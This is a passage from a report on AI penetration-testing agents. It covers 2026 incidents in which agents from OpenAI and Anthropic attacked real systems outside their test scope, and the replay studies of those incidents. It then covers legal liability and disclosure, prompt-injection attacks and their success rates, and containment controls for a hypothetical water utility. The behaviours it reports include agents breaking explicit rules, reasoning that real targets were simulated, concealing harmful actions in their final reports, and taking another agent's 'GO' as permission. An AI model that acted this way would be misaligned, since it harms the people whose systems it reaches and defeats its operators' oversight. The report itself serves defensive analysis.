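There is also a substantial case that test design contributed to the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. Some of AISI's prompts contained a mistake that made the challenge look unsolvable within its limits. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who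 founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the incidents had different causes but one common failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests.

Anthropic has held both views. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgment. It had rerun the models from chosen points in the original transcripts while altering the evidence in front of them:

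| Model | What happened in the incident | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Kept writing that the internet was simulated | Went on attacking when the signs of reality were clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable |
| Internal research model | Stopped on realising that its target was real | Continued the attack in most reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Knew the company was real but assumed it was in scope | Attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |

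The results for Opus 4.7 support the test-design explanation. Naming the permitted systems in the prompt might well have prevented that attack, and would have been easy to add. The results for Mythos 5 are much harder to explain that way. If it attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones, better evidence that they were real should have stopped it sooner.

In AISI's replay study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July test as a simulation and reached a similar result. Mythos 5 again frequently attacked, reasoning on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the actions in the original test did affect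 real people and organisations.

The replay really was a simulation, so Mythos 5 was right about its surroundings, though for bad reasons. That limits what the replay proves about July. But the same bad reasons appeared in July, when the maintainer was real, and an agent's lucky guess in a laboratory does not protect an operator. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. They also found similar results in models from other companies, so retraining Mythos 5 alone would not solve the problem.

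Newer models did better in Anthropic's replica of a test that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models recognising more often that they are in a test.

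Weak containment explains why the agents' attempts reached real people, and AISI (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Weak containment does not explain why Mythos 5 made so many more attempts than other models in the same test. For an organisation like the utility, safeguards still offer the quickest improvement, though not a complete one. Suppose an agent attacks something out of bounds in 10% of runs without safeguards, and safeguards cut that a hundredfold, to 0.1%. An agent that does 5,000 jobs a year would still be expected to do it

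5,000 × 0.001 = 5 times.

An agent probably exceeds its authorisation less often in ordinary jobs than in hacking tests, because ordinary jobs should give it fewer reasons to do so, but Transluce's findings suggest that it still happens sometimes.

### Who answers in law

The law firm Lewis Silkin distinguishes attacks that people carry out using AI from incidents that the AI itself causes. Computer crime law fits the attacks well but the AI-caused incidents badly, because an agent cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor has to prove what some person knew and intended.

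The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had searched a number-plate database in return for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A person exceeds their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The court did not decide whether written rules, as well as technical barriers, can put something off limits. The answer could decide a case about an agent whose password gives it access to more than the rules of engagement allow.

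In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many more machines than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter computers without authorisation, and prosecutors did not need to show that he intended the damage. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, meant their agents to attack practice targets, and nothing public suggests that anyone meant them to enter Hugging Face, so a conviction looks unlikely. Prosecutors would have a better argument against an operator who restarted an agent after learning that it had broken into outside systems, although carelessness alone would still not amount to intent.

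Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has similar requirements. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something with the intention of gaining access that they know is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if nobody entitled to control it has consented. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so someone who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find may be guilty without knowing the victims. The attempt need not succeed either, so a person who deliberately searched the divorce records site for a way past the block could be guilty even if they found nothing. An operator who had asked only for the records would lack the required knowledge that the access was unauthorised. A more serious offence covers recklessness about damage, but it also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

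A security firm that intends its agents to gain access is in a different position. For Cathedral, much would depend on whether Anthropic's rules authorised the entry, and on what Cathedral believed they allowed. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge security research done in good faith. The policy does not make unauthorised access authorised or prevent a company from suing.

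Victims may have better prospects in civil courts, where a claim of negligence requires proof of carelessness instead of intent. After the events of May and June, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen agents reaching the internet. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim must still prove fault and loss, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

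The same rules would apply to the utility if its own agent entered a supplier's network without authorisation. Thomson Reuters advises organisations to settle in advance who decides that an incident has occurred, how long they keep records of an agent's actions and whether their insurance covers "activity your own systems started".

### Which incidents must be disclosed

The EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. The Act requires only that reports be made "without undue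 delay", and the deadlines come from the Act's code of practice, which allows two days for disrupted infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

An agent that wrecked a European water utility's pumps would clearly qualify. The wiki takeover is a doubtful case because it did little damage, but the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before the story became public. It is also unclear whether the Act's duties cover models used only inside a company, because they apply to models placed on the EU market. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial model.

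No American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents, according to Nolan. California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company could easily conclude that the wiki and Hugging Face cases did not qualify. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not cover such events and should be widened.

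Disclosure in the United States has therefore depended largely on the companies. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. In September OpenAI said that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour and promised to publish its own framework.

The victim may have stricter duties than the agent's operator. State laws generally require an organisation that holds personal data to tell people when an outsider obtains their data. If a stray test agent copied the utility's billing records, the utility might have to notify its 60,000 customers, while the company running the agent might have no legal duty to tell the utility what had happened.

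## When an agent is hijacked by what it reads

OpenAI's agents attacked other people's systems without anyone asking them to. Prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something an agent reads, can also make an agent attack the wrong system. Agents that test security are especially exposed to it because much of what they read comes from machines that an adversary may control.

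### Why testing agents are exposed

When a testing agent connects to a server, it first reads the banner, a short text in which the server identifies its software, and then web pages, files and logs. Whoever controls the server can write all of these, and even a stranger whose login fails may leave text of their choice in a log. Unlike an agent that sorts office email, a testing agent has to examine odd text instead of skipping it, because the text may be a sign of the flaw it is looking for. It also holds attack tools and working passwords, so an intruder who hijacks it doesn't have to obtain them separately.

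A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of text. Software marks which parts came from the operator and which from a tool, but the marks are part of the same sequence. For each word it produces, the model calculates how much weight to give every earlier piece of text, with no separate input for who wrote a piece or whether that person may give instructions. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) traces prompt injection to this design and compares it to cross-site scripting, an old web flaw in which a browser runs an attacker's text as part of a trusted page.

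A model can be trained to give less weight to text from tools, but it must still work out where text comes from using markers and style, which an attacker can imitate. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) treats a hijacking as a model's mistake about who is speaking. In its sample attack, the user had explicitly warned the agent about malicious instructions.

### Hijacking, misuse and error

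If a testing agent sent the water utility's gateway password to a stranger, the log of its actions could look the same whether the agent had followed the tester's orders (misuse), followed instructions on a web page (hijacking) or sent a report to the wrong address (error). To tell these apart, an investigator also needs a record of everything the agent read beforehand.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people cannot realistically check the long records of an agent's actions for signs of manipulation, and that most users look only at its final answer. A hijacked agent can therefore go unnoticed if it finishes its normal task and reports success without mentioning the extra action the attacker wanted.

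Some cases fall between these categories. The OpenAI agent that took another agent's "GO" as permission to attack Hugging Face was not hijacked, because no outsider had planted the message. But it accepted an order from a source with no authority to give one, and hijackers exploit the same weakness.

### The confused deputy

A hijacked agent becomes a confused deputy, like the patching agent that erased firewall logs for an employee outside the privileged IT group. In the same guidance, from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To save time, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at installation. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The tool has few rights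 of its own, but through the agent the attacker can change contracts and approve payments.

The same pattern could arise if the water utility hired a firm to test both its office and its gateway. In this example, an intruder already controls an old office web server that once displayed meter readings. The gateway refuses connections from that server, but the firm's agent has a login for the gateway. The agent reads a page that the intruder has rewritten, mistakes part of it for an instruction and uses its login to do what the intruder wants.

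| Who trusts whom | Procurement agent | Testing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The owner trusts the agent with | Payments, email and contracts | Attack tools and a gateway login |
| The agent trusts | A minor tool | Text on an old web server |
| Others trust the agent because | Its approvals are normally valid | Its account is valid and staff expect a test |
| The attacker gains | Altered contracts and payments | A way through the gateway |

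Text on the old server can affect the gateway because the agent relies on that text and the gateway accepts the agent's login. Nobody at the utility decided to allow this. The test also makes the intruder harder to notice, since staff who would normally investigate a strange login at midnight have agreed to ignore the agent's.

The agencies warn against systems that check an agent's rights only at start-up, but checking them at every request would not be enough here, because the account is entitled to log in. The gateway would also have to check whose purpose the login served. If the agent had separate logins for separate jobs, the one it used for the office test would at least not work on the gateway.

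### What an adversary can change

T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, a survey from September, treat the testing agent itself as the target. They sort adversaries into three levels by what each can change, and name the trust boundary that each attack crosses:

| What the adversary can change | Boundary crossed | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through its training data or later adjustments | Model boundary, between the language model and the agent software built on it | A tampered model that overlooks flaws in one maker's controllers |
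| What the agent reads or remembers while it works | Context boundary, between trusted instructions and outside information | Planted text on the old web server |
| The agent's tools, plug-ins or messages to other agents | Execution boundary, between generated text and real actions | A scanning tool that returns forged results |

The attacker in the procurement case controlled a tool, while the utility's intruder only wrote on a page. T Y and Nath consider planted text and similar changes to what an agent reads the most realistic threat to deployed agents, because the systems they test are untrusted sources. Evidence from other kinds of agents supports this view. Shahriar and colleagues found that most published attacks on agents work without inside knowledge of the model.

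One attack can cross more than one boundary. The planted text crosses the context boundary when the agent accepts it as an instruction, and the execution boundary when the agent acts on it. Nothing happens to the gateway until the agent acts, so the utility can stop the attack at either boundary. If the agent stores the text in its memory, the danger lasts after the test ends. For example, a false note that the gateway's owner has forbidden all testing could keep the agent from finding a real flaw for months.

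T Y and Nath also rated 20 testing agents on their exposure to attacks during use, such as prompt injection. They rated 15 high, five medium and none low. They based these ratings on published designs and did not attack the agents. One open-source agent, CAI, was rated high in all six attack categories. That rating was meant for designs with no reported protection, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had published protections for CAI a year earlier.

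### How often injection succeeds

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested those protections on CAI, which comes from Alias Robotics, whose agent did well in the Dragos contest. They presented CAI with 14 kinds of planted text, ten times each, first without the protections and then with them. Successful attacks took about 20 seconds on average.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a much larger test on general-purpose agents. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models that were writing code, using software tools or operating a computer through its screen. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer hid this. For example, an agent asked to look for urgent email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

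AI companies also test their own models. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which show how much the result depends on the agent's task and the number of attempts.

| Agent | Attempts | Added defence | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, testing security | 140 in total | None | 91% of attempts | Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning |
| CAI, testing security | 140 in total | Four layers | 0% of attempts | Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning |
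| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mixed tasks | 19,600 in total | None reported | 8.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | 12,000 in total | None reported | 0.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | None | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | None | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Up to 200 | None | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
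| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Up to 200 | Anthropic's safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

A low success rate per attempt can hide a serious weakness. Attackers succeeded in only one of every 200 attempts against Opus 4.5, but they hijacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. They hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

Repeated attempts also work better in some situations than in others. If every attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would reach

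1 − 0.822⁸ = 79%

after eight attempts. In Anthropic's test, success had reached only about that level by the 200th attempt, probably because some situations gave way quickly and others hardly ever did. That is little comfort to an owner who does not know which kind they have. An agent that checks the same server every day gives whoever controls it 200 attempts in under seven months.

The competition was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But its rates exclude cases where the agent's answer revealed the harmful action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those.

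Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. But even if the true success rate were 2.3%, 129 independent trials would produce no successes about one time in 20.

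GPT-6 Sol resists direct injection better than indirect injection, according to OpenAI figures reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which someone talking to it tries to override its higher-ranking instructions, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside material. It therefore failed against about one in 35 indirect attacks, compared with one in 10,000 direct ones. A testing agent mostly faces indirect attacks.

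PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has an interest in the finding. None of these newer figures is for a testing agent, which may be easier to hijack than an office assistant using the same model because its job is to investigate suspicious text.

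*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing prompt injection tools aimed at agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within ten days in July, four research teams broke agents in four different ways, including by poisoning an agent's memory.

### Filtering input

A filter examines text before the agent reads it and blocks or labels anything that looks like an attack. It is cheap and stops known attacks. But the same instruction can work on a language model in many wordings and encodings, and a filter has to recognise them all. CAI already labelled server replies as data, but the agent still followed instructions planted in them. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suspect that the label made the text look more trustworthy.

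CAI's new protections stopped all 140 attempted attacks, but partly by looking for features of those same attacks. Their developers call the protections fragile. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods have beaten other defences whose reported attack success rate was once zero.

Filters are a particular problem for a testing agent because its evidence often looks like an attack. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If the utility's agent read 100,000 log lines a day, a filter with a 0.1% rate would wrongly withhold 100 of them, quite possibly including traces of a real intruder.

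### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's rules come first, then the user's requests, and text from tools should carry no authority. This training has probably produced much of the recent improvement. It blocks simple attacks well. In the competition, none of the sampled attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL also worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so an attacker who finds one can use it widely.

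A trained ranking is a strong tendency, but it can fail on text unlike anything in the training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. The competition contained similar repetition. One participant contributed every version of a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

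A testing agent also cannot ignore every instruction in what it reads. A controller's manual may explain how to check a setting safely, and the agent should follow it if it judges that the manual is genuine and the step serves its task. Claims of authority are especially hard to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust yet on an external prompt injection test, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. One example of such a claim is a planted note that the owner has extended the scope of a test.

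### Separating reading from acting

An owner can also split the agent into two models. The first reads the untrusted text but has no tools or passwords. The second has the tools but never receives the text, only answers from the first model in a fixed form, such as a version number or a choice from a list.

At the utility, the reader might examine the old web server and choose one of four answers: repaired, vulnerable, unclear or offline. The acting model then takes the step that the testers have set for that answer. An intruder who completely controls the reader can choose among these four permitted steps but cannot add another, such as logging in to the gateway. This protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack, which is why Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do next.

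The intruder can still make the reading model return a false answer. If it answers "repaired", the agent moves on and the flaw stays open. Separating the reading model from the acting model also removes much of the agent's advantage over a scanner, because a model limited to four answers can't report anything unexpected. If the owner adds a free-text field, planted instructions can pass through it to the acting model.

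The utility could apply strict separation to routine checks and let an agent explore freely only on a copy of the network, where it holds no real passwords. The utility would miss some of what free exploration of the live network could find, but a hijacking would do the most damage during that kind of test.

### Checking actions outside the model

Ordinary software can check each of the agent's actions before it happens and block any connection to an address outside the scope. The software applies fixed rules and does not read the planted text, so the text cannot change what it allows.

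A hijacked agent can be hard to catch because it may do nothing that looks forbidden. T Y and Nath point out that authorised and unauthorised commands differ little in security testing. The same login to the same server can serve a tester or an intruder. In the competition, too, the harmful actions were close to the agent's normal work. An attacker can also combine steps that are harmless on their own. Reading a password file may be part of the test, and so may uploading a report, but uploading a report that contains the passwords is a leak. To catch this, the checker has to follow the data from one step to the next.

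Checking an agent's commands will not catch a hijacking that changes only its conclusions. For example, planted text could lead the agent to report that a vulnerable server is safe, while every connection it makes stays in scope. To catch such errors, the utility could use a second tool to repeat a sample of the tests that found nothing. This should preferably be a conventional scanner, which does not follow instructions in the text it reads.

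Combining defences helps, though less than simple multiplication suggests. If a filter missed 10% of attacks, the model obeyed 3% of those and the checker missed 20% of the resulting actions, then

0.10 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.06%

of attacks would succeed, provided the failures were independent. They often will not be, because an attacker will look for text that passes the filter and also asks for something the checker allows. Shahriar and colleagues found no single kind of defence that was strong in robustness, coverage, cost and ability to scale, and stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive to run.

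### Decoys for an attacker's agent

Defenders can turn the same weakness against intruders. In August 2026 Booz Allen introduced Guile, a product that plants misleading signals across a network to draw an attacker's agent away from important systems. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, Guile also records how the agent chooses its next move and can trigger the customer's existing tools to contain it.

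At the utility, a decoy might be a fake SCADA server that looks easy to enter. Staff have no reason to log in to it, so any login is a warning. The time an attacker's agent wastes there could give the utility's one specialist a chance to respond, even if the agent eventually detects the decoy.

Booz Allen says that its coordinated methods cut the success rate of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests, so an agent that had succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts would succeed in fewer than three. Booz Allen sells the product, and to judge this result, outsiders would need to know which agents it tested and whether their operators knew about the decoys. An attacker who expects decoys can tell an agent to check for them or have a person review the agent's choices.

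Unlike an injected instruction, a decoy works if the agent merely believes it. A model that never obeyed planted text could still mistake a fake server for a real one, so decoys could still be useful even if models became better at resisting injection. Better resistance would also not protect defenders' agents from false information. An intruder who controls a server can make it look repaired, empty or not worth investigating, and the utility's testing agent may believe it.

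The utility's agent could also mistake the utility's own decoys for real machines, spend its budget on them and report their flaws. Giving the agent a list of decoys would prevent this, but a hijacked agent could pass the list to an intruder. The utility could instead keep the list in separate software that the agent cannot read, and have that software discard findings about decoys before they reach the repair queue.

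## Limits on what an agent may do

An agent's accounts, its network connections and the people in charge of it limit what it can do. These limits work outside the language model, so they restrain the agent even if an outsider has hijacked it, it has misread its task or it is looking for a forbidden shortcut. Every such limit has gaps, and a testing agent may find them because its job is to look for such weaknesses.

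### Five classes of risk

In their May 2026 guidance on agentic AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort the risks into five classes, according to where the weakness lies:

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more rights than its task needs | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is unsafe from the start | A system checks the agent's rights once and never again |
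| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended | A testing agent conceals a flaw instead of reporting it |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and others treat it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and each keeps a separate log |

One incident can involve every class, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents' credentials let them leave notes in a software store (privilege), and agents from different runs shared that store (design). The agents sought the test's answers instead of solving its tasks (behaviour), and one agent's "GO" triggered another's attack (structural). For several days, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in (accountability). The classes are therefore more useful as a checklist before an owner installs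 an agent than as a way to sort incidents afterwards.

The agencies recommend many controls but give no measurements of how well they work. The incidents of 2026 are a better guide to what each control would have stopped.

### Identity, credentials and rights

If the water utility's patching agent and email agent share an account, staff cannot tell which of them deleted a file, and they cannot suspend one without stopping both. The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Other systems then refuse any agent that is not on the register. A testing agent and the eight sub-agents it starts need nine identities, or the log will mix up their work. But an intruder who steals an agent's keys will still appear in every record as that agent.

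Credentials that expire when a job ends give a thief less time to use them. If someone copies a password at a random moment in its life, it will work for another six months on average if it lasts a year, but only two hours if it lasts four. Expiry protects much less against an attacker who hijacks the agent itself, because the agent already holds a valid credential and the attacker may need it for less than a minute.

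Least privilege works best when a central service checks every request. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over its scheduling tool, and the agent uses its old approval to reach sensitive account functions. A new check could have blocked that request. Such checks would not stop a confused deputy, an agent tricked into making requests that its permissions allow.

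The gap between the rights an agent is granted and what it can later do is larger when its job is to attack. The utility might give a testing agent the rights of an ordinary employee, but the agent will look for the passwords of people with more rights. Once it logs in as an administrator, the service that checks permissions treats it as one.

### Scope and isolation

Written instructions did not keep agents in scope in 2026. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access when it did, and OpenAI says its agent in AISI's test broke an explicit rule. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The three agencies recommend stating the scope in the instructions and enforcing it in the network. They say the agent should, where possible,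 be able to reach only a strict list of addresses, and any traffic it needs should pass through a monitored gateway.

A list of permitted addresses would have kept Anthropic's agents away from the outside companies they attacked, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from exchanging notes, because they did so through the software store, a permitted address intended for another purpose. Such a list also cannot control what happens beyond the first connection. If an agent takes over a permitted server, it can send commands from there to other machines, and those commands will carry only the server's address.

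Isolation means running the agent on separate machines and networks so that a failure there does not spread. NIST, NSA and CISA prefer single-use infrastructure, which staff discard after each run along with anything the agent left on it. This would have erased OpenAI's message board between runs, but not the public messages that one of AISI's agents left on the internet for later agents to find.

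The software that isolates an agent can be flawed. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI's agents reached the internet partly by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise designers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit such weaknesses. Physically disconnecting an agent from a network leaves it much less to exploit than a firewall does.

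### Logs and means of stopping

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of a mistake or an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person's approval before any records are deleted. These measures would have saved the firewall logs in their example of the patching agent. A reliable log doesn't prevent harm by itself, though. Anthropic had transcripts of its agents' break-ins but noticed the break-ins only when it searched its records later. Tools may also take actions that the log doesn't record. The log of a security test may contain every password the agent found, so the utility has to guard it closely.

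Operators should be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. They can cut its network connection, revoke its credentials and end its process. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills, which can reveal how long a stop takes. If an agent sends five requests a second and a stop takes 12 seconds, it will send another 60 requests before it stops. Drills can also reveal sub-agents that keep running after the main agent has stopped.

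Stopping an agent can also do damage. One halted halfway through a firewall change may leave the network exposed or cut off. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more systems than necessary. Good logs therefore make it easier to stop one agent and leave the rest of the business running.

### Human approval

Requiring human approval lets a person refuse a harmful action before it happens, which matters most when the action can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action will also misjudge whether to ask.

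An approver can still be wrong, as OpenAI's on-call staff were when they let testing continue after the June alert. An approver may also see only the agent's summary, which can be mistaken or come from a hijacked agent. Software separate from the agent should therefore show the approver the exact command and the machine it would affect.

The agent must also be unable to forge or misread an approval. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which would have shown that the message "GO" was not a valid approval. They also suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate risk, which is less convincing because copies of one model may make the same mistake.

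### Low-risk tasks and agents that attack

The May guidance advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A penetration test does not qualify, because it can disrupt services and produces a list of ways into the organisation. Taken literally, the advice rules out using agents for penetration tests on live networks.

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security, starting with lower-risk uses and widening an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope later.

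The two pieces of advice are compatible if the risk depends on where an agent works as well as on what it does. An agent attacking an isolated copy of the gateway can do little harm, but using the same agent on a live office network connected to a plant is high-risk. The agency doesn't draw this distinction explicitly, so owners have to decide for themselves which security tests count as low-risk.

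NIST, NSA and CISA offer a clearer criterion. They advise using AI to attack the controls around an agent only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems". They wrote this about tests of AI controls, but it applies equally well to a water utility because it accounts for the possibility that the agent will leave its scope. By this standard, the utility should disconnect its plant before letting an agent attack its office systems.

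Intruders already use testing agents, so a utility that never runs one against its own network may not learn what such agents can find there until an attacker uses one. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 30 November, reports numerous incidents in the United States involving agent software such as PentAGI, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA says that these tools let attackers work faster and against more targets but do not change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they exploit.

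### AI that advises or controls a plant

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued joint principles for AI in operational technology, which mostly concern AI that helps run a plant. In its summary, NSA (2025) advises owners to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The agencies prefer sending plant data out to an AI system over giving the system access to the plant's network. Suppose an agent plans pump maintenance. Every hour, the plant's historian database sends its readings over a one-way link to a copy in the office, and the agent works from that copy. Even if someone hijacks the agent, it has no connection through which to command a pump. The agent can still recommend leaving a failing pump in service, and an intruder who steals the copy can use it to study the plant.

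The agencies advise owners to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because AI may respond too slowly for the process and a problem may grow before operators notice it. If an agent proposed overnight water levels for the utility's tower, an operator could accept or reject each change, and the PLC could refuse any level outside a fixed range. The operator would also need a way to check each proposal independently of the agent, such as a second level sensor. Operators may stop checking after months of good proposals. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can also erode the skills people need to run equipment by hand.

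The plant must be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. Owners should set the thresholds for switching in advance. For example, if the agent sends no proposal for ten minutes, the PLC could go back to the set point it used before the utility had an agent. Manual control is harder to restore because it requires enough trained staff to run a dozen pump stations. Running without the agent for one day a month would show whether the utility has enough.

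An owner may also acquire AI without looking for it, because some industrial devices now come with it built in. This AI may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to ask vendors where the AI runs and to insist on being able to switch it off.

### A weekend test

Suppose a security firm uses an agent to test the utility from 8 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Monday, a total of 58 hours. The utility unplugs the gateway from the plant for the weekend and keeps an engineer on site, since nobody can work on the plant remotely. The firm has a tester on duty at all times. The two sides agree on these rules:

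| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The office machines and the office side of the gateway. A firewall blocks the agent's machine from every other address except the model provider's |
| Credentials | One account with an ordinary employee's rights, which expires every four hours unless the tester renews it |
| Forbidden actions | Contacting any plant device, changing stored data, resetting passwords, writing to staff, or guessing more than three passwords per account |
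| Approval points | Using a password the agent has found, taking control of a machine, or running an exploit that could crash a service |
| Stop conditions | An attempt to reach a blocked address, a service that fails for two minutes, a gap in the log, an unexplained plant alarm, or any sign of a path into the plant |

Before the test, the tester starts a harmless task and then tries to stop it. The main agent halts in four seconds, but a sub-agent keeps running on another machine. The firm fixes this and repeats the drill before letting the agent attack anything.

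At 11.10 p.m. on Saturday, the agent finds a password for the maintenance-planning server in a shared folder and asks to use it. The tester allows a short list of read-only commands on that server for 15 minutes. The agent looks up the server's network settings and sees a second network card with an address in the plant's range. A technician fitted the card years ago to copy the pumps' running hours, and nobody recorded the connection, which bypasses the gateway.

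The firewall around the agent blocks traffic from the agent's machine to the plant, but a command running on the maintenance server would bypass it by going out through the second card. Unplugging the gateway has not isolated the plant either. Both precautions relied on the utility's map of its own network, which the test has just shown to be wrong.

The limited approval still protects the plant, because the software that passes the agent's commands to the server accepts only those on the tester's list and would block a command to contact a PLC. The tester has to choose the listed commands carefully, because some commands that change nothing still send messages to other machines.

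If the agent reports the address and waits, it has followed its instructions. If it tries to contact a PLC and the software blocks the attempt, the pumps are just as safe, but the firm has learned that the agent will break an explicit rule. NIST, NSA and CISA would probably call this a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have led to an agent breaching its operator's limits. The firm should investigate it even though nothing was damaged.

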